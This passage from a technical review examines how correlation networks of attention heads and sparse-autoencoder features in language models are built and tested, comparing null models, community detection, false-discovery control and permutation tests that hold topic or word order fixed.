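Here oᵢ(t) is the output of head i at token t, and R(t) is the residual stream vector. Li and colleagues compare this step to a common correction in brain imaging that removes the average signal of the whole brain. That correction can create negative correlations, so Li and colleagues set all negative values to zero before looking for communities. This also discards any real negative correlations between heads.

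Llama-3.1-8B is a useful check because some of its heads share weights. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, and its values determine what information it takes. Each layer has 32 heads in groups of four. The heads in a group share key and value weights but have their own query and output weights.

Li and colleagues ran the model on about 50,000 tokens. After they removed the shared signal, heads in the same layer had an average absolute correlation of 0.360 if they belonged to the same group and 0.176 if they did not. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the group labels. The communities also partly followed the groups. On average, 79.5 per cent of the heads in a group fell into the same community, compared with 68.5 per cent after shuffling within layers.

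These correlations reflect real structure in the network, but heads in the same layer have no direct links to each other. Heads in the same group correlate more because their outputs come from a shared source, the same input processed with some of the same weights.

### What the correction changed

Li and colleagues gave results for GPT-2 Small both with and without the correction. They ran the model on 100,000 tokens of general text, divided its 144 heads into communities, and compared these with the seven roles that earlier researchers had assigned to 26 of the heads. They measured agreement by normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the communities match the roles perfectly and 0 if they give no information about them.

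| | Agreement with known roles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 0.41 |
| After removing the shared signal | 0.37 |
| Random weights, either version | 0.05 |
| Trained network, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 |

The correction did not improve the match and may have made it slightly worse. With only 26 heads, a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with random weights also makes the result look stronger than it is. When there are few heads and many roles, even arbitrary communities will agree with the roles to some extent. Shuffling the roles gave an agreement of 0.17, so it is fairer to compare 0.41 or 0.37 with that. The difference is still clear, and one as large would occur by chance in at most about one in 500 shuffles.

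Depth could account for some of the link between the heads' roles and their activity. Heads that share a role tend to be in the same or nearby layers, and heads in the same layer correlate strongly. Shuffling roles among all 26 heads doesn't control for depth, because it breaks the link between role and depth as well as the link between role and activity. Li and colleagues also tested the communities against a randomised network, but network scientists dispute the use of this kind of null model for correlation data.

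The correction's small effect is not surprising, because it holds only one number fixed. A full partial correlation between two heads in Llama would control for the other 1,022 heads. The heads' input, the residual stream, has 4,096 dimensions, and two vectors of the same length can point in completely different directions.

Suppose the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates were independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and two heads correlated at 0.5 only because both responded to the square of one coordinate. That square would correlate at only 1/64 with the squared length of the whole vector, so controlling for squared length would reduce the correlation between the heads from 0.5 to 0.4999. In real residual streams, variance is spread less evenly across coordinates, so length can carry more information than this, but controlling for it cannot remove everything the heads share.

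The paper's formula also labels the residual stream with a superscript zero, which would normally mean the stream before the first layer. If so, the correction controls only for the length of the token's initial vector. In Llama, that length depends on the token and not on the preceding text.

### Do correlated heads have strong connections?

To measure connections from the weights alone, Li and colleagues multiplied each head's weights for values and output to get a matrix, OV, that describes what the head writes to the stream. Multiplying the weights for queries and keys gives another matrix, QK, that describes how the head chooses where to attend. The connection from an earlier head A to a later head B is:

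S(A → B) = ‖OV_A · QK_B‖ + ‖OV_A · QK_Bᵀ‖ + ‖OV_A · OV_B‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The three terms measure how strongly A's output can influence B's queries, keys and values. The measure grows with the size of the weights as well as with how well the directions line up, so a head with large weights can score highly even where the alignment is poor.

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between S and the activity correlations across all pairs with an earlier and a later head. Llama's overall match was 0.075, so connection strength accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in activity correlation. The match was 0.173 in the first third of the layers, 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the last. The match is therefore weak for pairs that can be directly linked, and the strongest evidence that activity reflects the weights comes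 from pairs in the same layer, which cannot be.

The pattern across depth differs between models. Pythia-160M also had its best match in the early layers, but GPT-2 Small reached 0.20 in both the middle and late thirds. Its overall figure was still slightly negative. Pooling pairs from different depths can hide a relationship that exists within each depth, just as mixing code and prose can create one.

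Image networks offer some support for a better match near the input. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) correlated the activity of neurons in consecutive layers of a spiking network, whose neurons send on/off signals as biological ones do. In the first layers, directly connected pairs contributed to the strongest positive and negative correlations. These were ordinary correlations, so finding the pattern did not require conditioning.

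An edge drawn between two Llama heads because they are correlated gives very little information about how strongly the weights connect them. This weak match does not prove that the correlations are misleading, partly because the activity measure ignores direction, while S depends on it.

### Testing the groups by removing them

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied the Ising method to attention heads and then tested whether the resulting groups affected the model. For each of 2,000 passages, Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at one position. A head counted as on if this weight was above that head's median across the passages, so every head was on for half of them. Xu fitted an Ising model, clustered the heads by the size of their couplings, and set the output of one cluster to zero. For comparison, Xu did the same with five random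 sets of heads, each the same size as the cluster.

In two ordinary language models with about a billion parameters, removing the clusters did more damage than removing random heads. In OLMo 1B, removing ten heads reduced next-token prediction accuracy on natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent. In Pythia 1B, removing nine reduced it from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent.

All of these heads were in the first few layers, though, while the standard procedure draws random heads from the whole model. Early heads might matter more whether or not they form a group. The difference was less clear in another test on OLMo, where the random heads came from the same layer as the cluster. Removing the cluster raised the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 1.85, while removing random sets raised it by an average of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

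These tests show what a group contributes to the output, but not whether its couplings are correct. Conditioning did worse in Xu's direct comparison. Clusters based on mutual information, which measures the dependence between two heads without holding anything else fixed, matched the known types of head about twice as well as clusters based on Ising couplings. Xu did not remove the mutual information clusters, so it isn't known whether removing them would also have had a larger effect on the model's output.

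Xu suggests that the median split may be responsible, because the Ising model's advantage with always-on features disappears when every head is on half the time. A more general explanation is that conditioning weakens the evidence for a group whose members share a source. In the earlier example, where ten features each equal the same unmeasured cause plus noise, every pair has a marginal correlation of 0.5 but a partial correlation of only 0.1. The marginal correlation is more useful for finding features that belong together, while the partial correlation is better suited to finding direct links.

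The method worked less well in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. On natural text, the clusters had no relationship to the known types of head. Xu then conditioned on which MLPs the model used, sorting the passages into four sets and fitting a separate Ising model to each. In one set, agreement with the known types rose to 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across ten random divisions of the passages, the best agreement averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151.

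But removing a cluster of 22 heads from this set lowered the model's loss, by 0.65 on the passages in the set and by 1.25 on the others. The evidence on whether the cluster is a working circuit is mixed, though Xu concludes that it is not. On the passages in the set, the model's score for the correct token fell by 1.52, more than when random heads were removed. This counts as damage by Xu's own criteria, although the paper lists it as an effect in the wrong direction.

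### Arrows between features in one layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, used conditional relationships to draw arrows between features. They trained an SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, averaging the activations over each question from three reasoning tests. They took the 64 features that were active most often and predicted each one from the others with linear regression. One penalty removed weak connections and another discouraged loops, leaving 226 to 260 arrows for each test in a consistent order.

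Meherab and colleagues say that these arrows capture causal dependencies. To support this, they ran what they call interventions, in which they set a feature to zero and measured how much downstream features changed. Features with many outgoing arrows had 5.65 times as much effect as random features.

However, they calculated these changes from the fitted regression and never ran GPT-2 with the feature removed. If Wᵢⱼ is the regression weight from feature i to feature j, setting i to zero changes the prediction for j by exactly i's activation times Wᵢⱼ. The test therefore measures the weights of the graph it is supposed to check. Random features often had no outgoing arrows, which made their effect zero and pushed many ratios to the cap of 10.

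The arrows could not be direct links in any case, because all 64 features are in the same layer. A real intervention would set one of these features to zero inside GPT-2 and measure the change in later layers or in the model's answer.

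## What does a null model of a correlation network hold fixed?

Conditioning can only account for causes that researchers have measured. A null model instead generates artificial data that share chosen properties with the real data, such as how often each feature is active, but are otherwise random. If the artificial data show as much correlation or clustering as the real data, the chosen properties are enough to explain it.

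Researchers usually generate hundreds or thousands of artificial data sets and calculate the same statistic for each. The p value is the share of these data sets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. By convention, the real data set is counted among the artificial ones, so with 10,000 artificial data sets the smallest possible p value is 1/10,001.

A small p value means that the properties the null model keeps do not explain the result, but anything it destroys still could. For example, shuffling a feature's activations across tokens destroys both any effect that another feature has on it and the tendency of both features to be active in code. Either could explain why the real correlation is much larger than the shuffled ones. A null model that keeps more properties rules out more explanations, but a test cannot detect a relation that its null model keeps.

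### Shuffling, phase randomisation and rotation

The simplest null model shuffles each variable's values independently. A shuffled feature keeps its firing rate and activation sizes, but loses both its correlations with other features and its autocorrelation.

Shuffling removes the autocorrelation, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. In the earlier example of two unrelated features with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their correlation over 20,000 tokens was 0.022. In shuffled data it would be 0.007. A correlation of 0.03 is therefore more than four standard deviations from zero if we use the shuffled data, but only 1.4 if we account for autocorrelation.

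Phase randomisation keeps the autocorrelation. It uses the Fourier transform to write a series as a sum of waves, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds them back together. This can turn the series 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which has different values but the same mean and variance. Li and colleagues, who include phase randomisation among the null models in their study of attention heads, say it also keeps the distribution of values, but the basic method does not. The artificial series in *Inferring complex networks from time series of dynamical systems* (2012) keep both the autocorrelation and the distribution.

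Masuda and colleagues also describe a rotation method. It joins the two ends of each series to make a ring, then turns each ring by a random amount, so 1, 0, 0, 0 could become 0, 0, 1, 0. Rotation keeps all the values, and keeps their order except at the join.

All three methods treat each variable separately, so they also remove correlation caused by anything that affects two variables at the same time. If a corpus contains both code and prose, rotating two features by different amounts will line up one feature's activity in code with the other's in prose. With enough passages, the correlation of 0.12 in the earlier code example would be far larger than any in the rotated data, even though the features are independent within code and within prose.

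### Row and column totals

Ecologists who study which species live together use a null model for on/off data that keeps one shared influence. Their data form a table with a row for each species, a column for each site, and a 1 wherever the species is present. The null model keeps the number of sites where each species occurs and the number of species at each site. In a table of features and tokens, these totals correspond to each feature's firing rate and the number of features active on each token.

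To randomise the table, a program finds a species that lives on island A but not B and another that lives on B but not A, then swaps their islands. No swap changes any of the totals, and after many swaps the table is close to a random one with the same totals.

Suppose there are 100 species and 100 islands. Twenty large islands have 50 species each, 80 small ones have 10 each, and every species lives on 18 islands. If a researcher shuffles each species' islands independently, two species will share 3.2 islands on average. If the researcher also keeps the number of species on each island fixed, the average is 5.7, because most of the overlap occurs on large islands. Two species that share six islands therefore look strongly associated in the first comparison, but island size explains almost all of the overlap.

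The average of 5.7 is the same in the real table as in every randomised one, because randomising preserves the number of species on each island, and that number determines how many pairs occur together there. This null model can therefore show that some pairs occur together more than others, but not that species in general tend to occur together.

### Keeping the average correlation or each variable's total

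The Hirschberger-Qi-Steuer (H-Q-S) model generates random covariance matrices. It keeps the average variance of the variables, and the average and variance of the covariances between them. If the input is a correlation matrix, these covariances are correlations.

H-Q-S gives each variable a list of random Gaussian numbers and calculates the covariance of two variables as the dot product of their lists. The length of the lists controls how much the covariances vary. For correlations with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, H-Q-S uses lists of 99 numbers, however many samples the real data contain.

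H-Q-S gives every pair of variables the same expected correlation. Real data often have hubs, which are variables that correlate with many others, and hubs alone could make a finding differ from H-Q-S.

*Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (Masuda, Kojaku and Sano, 2018) proposes a null model that keeps the hubs. On average, it preserves each variable's variance and its strength, which is the sum of its correlations with all the other variables. Among the distributions that do this, the model uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. This distribution is Gaussian, and each off-diagonal entry of its precision matrix is a sum βᵢ + βⱼ, with one term for each variable in the pair. A model of 500 variables therefore has 1,000 parameters, whereas an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 125,000.

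Masuda, Kojaku and Sano checked that the null model removes group structure by simulating 500 variables in four groups. Variables in the same group shared a signal, and all 500 shared a weaker one. The simulated correlation matrix had four unusually strong directions of variation, one for each group. Matrices from the null model had only one, which reflected the variables' different strengths.

They then applied three null models to five real data sets: a questionnaire about motivation at school, brain scans of two people, and share prices from Japan and the United States. The white-noise model in the table below assumes that all variables are independent. Clustering is the tendency of two variables to be linked to each other when both are linked to a third. They measured it in two ways, with ordinary correlations and with partial mutual information, which controls for the third variable.

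| Null model | Clustering from ordinary correlations | Clustering from partial mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Higher than the null in all five | Higher than the null in all five |
| H-Q-S | Varied between data sets | Varied between data sets |
| Configuration model for correlations | Lower than the null in all five | Higher than the null in all five, but not significantly for Japanese shares |

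Networks built from ordinary correlations in brain scans and share prices have unusually high clustering compared with one null model and unusually low clustering compared with another. Calling a correlation network "highly clustered" therefore means little unless the researchers name the null model they used.

Matrices from the configuration model vary less when they are based on more samples, so with thousands of time points even a small difference from the null model can be statistically significant.

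### Random matrix theory

Random matrix theory predicts the overall pattern of correlations among independent variables. It does so through the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its separate directions of variation. If independent variables each have variance 1, all the eigenvalues would be exactly 1 in an infinite sample. In a finite sample they spread out. When the number of variables N and the number of samples L are both large, and L is larger than N, the eigenvalues fall between the Marchenko-Pastur bounds:

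λ₋ = (1 − √(N/L))²

λ₊ = (1 + √(N/L))²

With 1,000 variables and 10,000 samples, the bounds are 0.47 and 1.73. An eigenvalue of 1.5 could easily come from independent variables, but an eigenvalue of 5 could not. With 100,000 samples, the bounds narrow to 0.81 and 1.21.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, applied this to the daily returns of 445 American shares over 2,500 days. The upper bound was about 2. The largest eigenvalue was about 175, or 39 per cent of the total variance, and reflected the tendency of all shares to rise and fall with the market. A few other eigenvalues also exceeded the bound.

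When MacMahon and Garlaschelli shuffled each share's returns, the eigenvalues matched the theory. This does not test whether the theory suits the unshuffled data, because its bounds assume independent samples and shuffling removes any autocorrelation. Variables that are independent of each other but autocorrelated would produce a wider range of eigenvalues than the theory predicts.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli use the theory to build two null models. One keeps only the part of the correlation matrix whose eigenvalues are below the upper bound, which they treat as noise. The other also keeps the part for the largest eigenvalue, which represents a global trend. Subtracting this second model from the correlation matrix leaves the correlations within groups of shares.

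Keeping the global trend also changes which eigenvalues count as noise. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to N, so one very large eigenvalue leaves less for the others. Masuda and colleagues give the corrected upper bound as:

λ̃₊ = (1 − λ_max/N) · λ₊

For the American shares, this lowers the bound from about 2.0 to 1.2, so an eigenvalue of 1.5 counts as noise under the null model with the higher bound but as evidence of group structure under the one with the lower bound.

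The largest eigenvalue represents a common trend only if every variable moves in the same direction along its eigenvector. Even then, MacMahon and Garlaschelli caution that separating the trend from the groups is sometimes only approximate.

Masuda and colleagues describe a successful use of this null model on neurons in the biological clock of mice. The neurons are so synchronised that ordinary network methods could not separate them into groups. After subtracting noise and the global trend, researchers found an inner and an outer population that were negatively correlated. The negative correlation alone is weak evidence that the two populations oppose each other, because the method always produces groups that are, on average, negatively correlated with each other after the null model is subtracted. The clear spatial arrangement is better evidence because the method used no information about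 location.

### Why rewiring a correlation network misleads

The usual null model for other kinds of network is the ordinary configuration model, which keeps the number of edges at each node and connects the nodes at random. Researchers often generate it by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges, much as ecologists swap islands between species. But ecologists make the swaps in the data, and every table of data has a valid correlation matrix. Swapping edges in a correlation network can produce combinations of correlations that no data could have.

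Correlations constrain one another. If feature i has a correlation of 0.9 with both j and k, then j and k must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Edges in a friendship network have no such constraint, since two people with a mutual friend may never have met.

Random data therefore produce clustered networks. Suppose a researcher takes 20 samples of many independent Gaussian variables and draws an edge wherever the correlation is above 0.5. Any given pair has a 1.2 per cent chance of an edge, but if both variables correlate at 0.6 with a third, the chance rises to about 18 per cent. Rewiring the network removes most of this clustering, so even a network built from pure noise will look unusually clustered compared with its rewired versions.

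With 100,000 independent samples, chance correlations are too small for this to matter much. But real correlations still constrain each other, and autocorrelation reduces the effective number of samples.

Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, showed that measuring connections by correlation is enough to make a network more clustered than a random one. This affects the claim that brains are "small-world" networks, which combine high clustering with short paths between nodes. *Inferring complex networks from time series of dynamical systems* built networks from independent time series with the same length, values and frequencies as real recordings. These networks would probably also count as small-world by the usual comparison with random networks.

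The choice of null model can also affect comparisons between groups, as Hosseini and Kesler (2013) found in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*. They built correlation networks from the volumes of 90 brain regions in 28 young survivors of leukaemia and 31 healthy controls, and used three null models: rewired networks, H-Q-S, and correlations between randomised volumes. Both groups had small-world networks under all three, but the differences between the groups depended on the null model. In networks with more edges, which group scored higher also depended on it. Hosseini and Kesler conclude that none of the three is perfect.

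The same problem could affect research on language models. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) connects small-world structure in networks of attention heads to reasoning performance. It measures the links between heads with canonical correlations, which extend ordinary correlation to vectors. If researchers compare such a network with a rewired one, some of the small-world structure they find could come from the use of correlations.

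### The null model inside community detection

The Louvain algorithm, which both Bhalla and colleagues and Li and colleagues used to divide networks into communities, normally includes the ordinary configuration model in its calculations. It looks for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ ( Wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m )

The sum includes only pairs of nodes in the same community. Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i, and 2m is the sum of kᵢ over all nodes. kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected weight of the edge between i and j under the configuration model.

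MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out what this term means if the weights are correlations. If each variable has variance 1 and X_tot is the sum of all the variables, then:

kᵢkⱼ/2m = r(xᵢ, X_tot) · r(xⱼ, X_tot)

This is the product in the three-variable formula for partial correlation, with X_tot as the variable held fixed. Ordinary modularity therefore favours grouping two variables that correlate more than their shared relationship with the total would explain. If the variables were independent, their expected correlation would be zero.

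The difference matters most when the groups have unequal sizes. Suppose 100 variables form two independent groups, one of 90 and one of 10, and the variables within each group are perfectly correlated. The formula gives an expected correlation of 0.99 within the large group and 0.01 within the small one. Although the real correlation is 1 in both, a pair in the large group adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a pair in the small group adds 0.99. If the groups were the same size, the expected correlation would be 0.5 for every pair, so a pair within either group would add the same amount, 0.5.

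Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, multiply the expected weight by a resolution parameter and try several values. MacMahon and Garlaschelli point out that this cannot fix the problem, because it scales all the expected correlations by the same factor.

The objection affects how Li and colleagues divided attention heads into communities, and therefore how well those communities matched the heads' known roles and the groups of heads that share weights. It also affects their modularity score, 0.176 for GPT-2 Small and 0.008 for a copy with random weights. They first set negative correlations to zero, so MacMahon and Garlaschelli's formula applies only approximately, but the expected weights still come from the same null model.

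Li and colleagues present evidence that the communities match known roles and groups. They tested the match by keeping the communities fixed and shuffling the heads' labels, which is valid however they chose the communities. A better null model might have produced different communities with a stronger or weaker match. They also list a rewired network as a null model for modularity, but do not report a result from it.

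Their other main results do not depend on communities. These include the stronger correlations between heads that share weights, the connection strengths calculated from the weights, and the weak match between those strengths and the heads' activity.

Masuda, Kojaku and Sano compared several replacements for the expected weight in modularity. They first tested each one on matrices from their own configuration model, which should contain no communities. Using H-Q-S as the null model produced significant communities for all five data sets, and assuming independent variables produced them for two, so both are unsuitable. The noise-only model from random matrix theory produced false communities only for the questionnaire, and the version with a global trend produced none.

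The brain scans did not show which of the remaining null models is best. The configuration model for correlations gave the communities that best matched the known functions of brain regions, but the noise-only model gave the most similar communities for the two people. Its Jaccard index was 0.57, compared with 0.42 for the model that also kept the global trend and 0.31 for the configuration model.

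### Scola

Kojaku and Masuda (2019), in *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices*, used null models to decide which edges to draw. Their method, Scola, writes the correlation matrix as:

C = C_null + W

C_null contains the correlations expected under the chosen null model, and W contains the differences from C_null. Two variables get an edge only if their entry in W is not zero. If the expected correlation is 0.55, an observed correlation of 0.6 may not produce an edge, and an observed correlation of zero could produce a negative edge.

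Scola chooses W to maximise:

−log det C − tr(SC⁻¹) − Σ λᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|

where S is the correlation matrix of the sample. As in the graphical lasso, the first two terms measure fit and the penalty sets most of the entries of W to zero. The penalty λᵢⱼ is smaller for pairs whose observed correlation is far from the null model's prediction, so that strong edges can keep their full weight.

Scola can also choose between null models, using the kind of score that Epskamp and Fried recommend for the graphical lasso. The score penalizes the null model's parameters as well as the edges, so a null model with more parameters has to fit better to be chosen. White noise has no parameters, H-Q-S has one, and the configuration model has one for each variable.

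Kojaku and Masuda tested Scola on countries' exports of 988 products, correlating products both in the same year and ten years apart. For comparison, they built a network by linking the most strongly correlated pairs, with as many edges as Scola's network. Scola left 56 per cent of those pairs unconnected for 1972–1991 and 93 per cent for 1992–2011. Most of the strong correlations in the later period were therefore close to the values expected under the configuration model.

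Scola's estimates also predicted exports ten years ahead better than the raw correlations did, with about a third of the squared error for the earlier period and two thirds for the later one. But the raw matrix had 1.9 million entries estimated from about 1,400 samples, so any method that greatly reduced the number of parameters might have improved the predictions. The improvement is therefore not strong evidence for the null model.

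The main version of Scola compares ordinary correlations with a null model and does not control for other variables. A variant also controls for them, by estimating differences from the null model's precision matrix. With white noise as the null model, the simplest possible choice, this variant is the same as the graphical lasso.

Adding a better null model to the graphical lasso improved its score in all five comparisons (two periods of exports, two of American share prices and one of Japanese share prices). Overall, the main version with the configuration model did best for exports and American shares, while the variant with H-Q-S did best for Japanese shares, so controlling for other variables did not always help.

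Scola cannot directly use the null models from random matrix theory, because their matrices often have no inverse. It is also slow. A network of 1,930 variables took about three hours, and the time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so 16,384 features would take about eleven weeks on the same computer.

### False discoveries among dependent tests

Scola estimates the whole network at once. If researchers instead test each pair separately, they must correct for the number of tests. There are 134 million pairs among 16,384 features, so a p-value threshold of 0.05 would give about 6.7 million edges even if no features were correlated.

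The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This keeps the chance of even one false edge at or below 5 per cent, even though the tests are dependent because many pairs share a feature. Masuda and colleagues criticise the correction for assuming independence, but it does not require that assumption. However, it is so strict that it can miss many real correlations.

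Masuda and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of edges that are false. It sorts the p values of all M pairs from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which:

p₍ᵢ₎ < 0.05 · i / ( M · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) )

It then draws edges for the i pairs with the smallest p values. On average, at most 5 per cent of these edges will be false. The sum in the denominator ensures this however the tests depend on each other. For 134 million pairs the sum is about 19, so the procedure is stricter than Bonferroni if there are fewer than 20 edges to find, and more lenient if there are many. With a million edges, the threshold would be about 0.00002.

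A threshold this low is a problem for null models based on random data sets. With 10,000 of them, no p value can be below 0.0001. The procedure would draw no edges unless about 5.2 million pairs reached that minimum.

The network-based statistic, a method from brain imaging, tests connected components instead of individual edges. A connected component is a set of nodes joined by paths of edges. Researchers keep the pairs that pass a chosen threshold, find the components they form, and randomise the data many times to see how large components become by chance. A significant result applies to a component as a whole and does not show which of its edges are real.

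If the null hypothesis is that two features are independent, none of these methods will remove an edge between features that correlate only because both are common in code.

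## Which null model suits a claim about learned features?

The right null model depends on the claim. A claim that two features are linked by more than topic needs to be tested against shuffled data in which both features still follow the topic. This isn't necessary if the claim is only that the features are active together more often than expected by chance. Kojaku and Masuda choose between null models by how well each one fits the data, but the best-fitting model may not suit the claim.

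Most claims about links between learned features are of four kinds:

| Claim | Null model | What a rejection shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features are active together more often than their firing rates imply | Shuffle each feature over tokens, in whole documents or by rotation | Chance does not explain the co-activation | Whether they share only a topic, a position or a type of token |
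| Two features are active together more often than their shared topic implies | Shuffle only among tokens with the same topic, position and type | Those causes, as labelled, do not explain all of the co-activation | Whether a missing or badly labelled cause explains the rest, and whether either feature affects the other |
| The links exist because of training | Give the same architecture random weights and train a new SAE on it | Training changed the pattern of links | Whether the network learned the links or only learned to recognise topics |
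| The links exist because of what this SAE learned | Train an SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values | The learned dictionary adds something to the pattern | Whether the network uses the features, and whether the text explains the links |

Some claims do not require holding topic fixed. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to find properties that tend to occur in the same documents. Its aim is to describe a data set, so a shared topic is part of the result. The paper compares its pairs with 100 random pairs of features, most of which had low scores.

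*The Geometry of Concepts* tests whether features that are active in the same blocks of 256 tokens also have similar directions. It uses two null models, shuffled cluster labels and random feature directions, and the real results were 954 standard deviations from the first and 74 from the second. Both null models suit the claim. But the clusters correspond to kinds of document, such as code and mathematics, dialogue, and scientific papers, so the results are not evidence that the features in a cluster share anything beyond the kind of text they respond to.

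### A million tokens of code and prose

In the earlier example, 10 per cent of tokens are code. Two features are each active on 20 per cent of code tokens and 1 per cent of other tokens, independently within each group. In a million tokens, each feature is active on 29,000, and both are active on about 4,090 (4,000 in code and 90 elsewhere).

If two features are active on a and b of the n tokens in a group, shuffling them within the group gives:

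expected joint activations = ab/n

variance = ab(n − a)(n − b) / ( n²(n − 1) )

If we shuffle over the whole corpus, we expect the two features to fire together on 29,000²/1,000,000 = 841 tokens, with a standard deviation of 28. The real count is 115 standard deviations higher. If we shuffle separately within code and within prose, we expect 20,000²/100,000 + 9,000²/900,000 = 4,090 tokens, which is about the real count, so the pair shows no link under this null model.

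Keeping the tokens in order within each document does not solve the problem. Suppose the corpus consists of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 100 of the documents are code. A researcher can shuffle whole documents, pairing one feature's activations in each document with the other feature's activations in a randomly chosen document. The expected number is still 841. The standard deviation is larger, because the result depends on how many code documents happen to be paired with each other.

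| Shuffle | Expected joint activations | Standard deviation | Distance of the real pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, whole corpus | 841 | 28 | 115 standard deviations |
| Whole documents, whole corpus | 841 | 106 | 31 standard deviations |
| Tokens, within code and within prose | 4,090 | 51 | 0 |

Shuffling documents makes the evidence look less extreme, but a researcher would still conclude that the features are linked.

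### Keeping the order of the text

Testing against a token shuffle can make independent series look linked. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) simulated pairs of independent on/off series with 300 steps, where each series had a 10 per cent chance of jumping to a random state at every step. Fisher's exact test, which is equivalent to shuffling all the values, usually found a link.

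Harris's own test shifts one series by up to 19 steps in either direction and counts how many shifts give an association at least as strong as the unshifted one. It detected a link in 10 of 1,000 independent pairs and 869 of 1,000 linked pairs.

Short shifts suit text because moving a feature by up to 19 tokens usually leaves it on the same topic. A pair linked only by topic should be about as strongly associated after the shift as before, so the test partly controls for topic without labels. It does not control for the type of token, and it requires one of the two series to be stationary, which rules out passages that switch from prose to code.

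With 19 steps, the conservative version of the test cannot give a p value below 0.05. A researcher could run it on each document separately and count the positive results. If the features were independent, 1,000 documents would give at most 50 on average. About 100 positive results would be enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 134 million pairs.

Testing every possible rotation of a series allows smaller p values, down to 1 divided by the length of the series, or one in a million for a million tokens. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) uses Fourier transforms to calculate the correlation at every rotation, which is much faster than trying them one by one. According to the paper, using every rotation does not make the test valid if the statistical properties of the series change along its length.

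In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) favour a method much like shuffling documents. They reconstructed properties of speech from the electrical brain activity of 121 people listening to a story. One of the highest correlations was for a very slow rhythm in the loudness of the speech. That rhythm contains almost no information about what the speaker said, but slow signals easily line up by chance.

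Geirnaert and colleagues argue that shuffling, rotation and phase randomisation each test a different null hypothesis, so they are not interchangeable. They prefer to compare each brain response with a mismatched segment of speech, which leaves both signals unchanged and breaks only the relation between them.

### How finely to divide the text

A shuffle within topics is a local permutation test, which shuffles only among samples with similar values of the confounder. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that the test is exact when the confounder takes discrete values that recur in the data, such as a short list of topics. This holds only if the topic labels capture the whole confounder.

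Suppose a classifier mistakes a tenth of the code for prose. Shuffling within the two groups it produces gives an expected 3,733 joint activations. The actual count, 4,090, is only 10 per cent higher, but it is seven standard deviations above the expected count. A Bonferroni correction for 134 million pairs requires a little over six, so the pair would pass.

More text makes this problem worse. With the same classifier, the pair would be 2.3 standard deviations from the null model at 100,000 tokens and 23 at 10 million. Kim and colleagues prove this more generally. As the sample grows, the test can detect smaller differences within each group, so the groups have to become finer to prevent false positives.

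Finer groups also have a drawback, because they leave more tokens alone in their group, with nothing to swap with. Those tokens contribute nothing to the test. With 100 topics, 10 ranges of position and 50,000 types of token, there are 50 million possible groups for a million tokens. Kim and colleagues show that conditional independence becomes difficult or impossible to test when the same value of the confounder rarely recurs, and the full text before a token almost never recurs.

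One proposed compromise, called double binning, is to shuffle within fine groups but measure the association over coarser ones. The fine groups limit false positives, and the coarse ones retain more power to detect a real link.

In their main analysis, the number of groups grows as n^(2/5), which would be about 250 for a million samples. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, show that much smaller groups can also work. Even with groups of two, the test loses at most a constant factor in power, as long as the joint distribution of the two variables changes smoothly with the confounder.

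To apply this to features, a researcher would pair each token with another of similar topic, position and type, without using the two features' activations. Only pairs in which each feature is active on exactly one token are informative. In those pairs, if the features are independent given the shared causes, they are as likely to be active on different tokens as on the same one.

In the code example, matching tokens at random gives about 3,870 matches with both features on the same token and 620 with them on different tokens, a ratio of 6.2, which equals the odds ratio calculated earlier. Matching code with code and prose with prose gives about 2,650 of each, a ratio of 1. So the method provides an effect size as well as a test.

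### Token types and word order together

Both papers on local permutation assume independent samples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Shuffling whole documents within a topic avoids this problem, but it does not hold token type fixed.

For example, suppose a tenth of the tokens in a code document are line breaks, and two features are each active on half of the line breaks and nowhere else. If the features are independent among line breaks, a document of 1,000 tokens will have about 25 joint activations. Line breaks rarely fall in the same places in two documents, so shuffling documents reduces the expected number to 2.5. The features would look strongly linked even though all they have in common is that both are active only on line breaks.

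One remedy is to subtract the effect of token type first. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) does something similar for other time series, regressing both series on the control variables and then rotating one set of residuals. In one application this gave a p value of 0.0175, about three times the value from rotating the original series.

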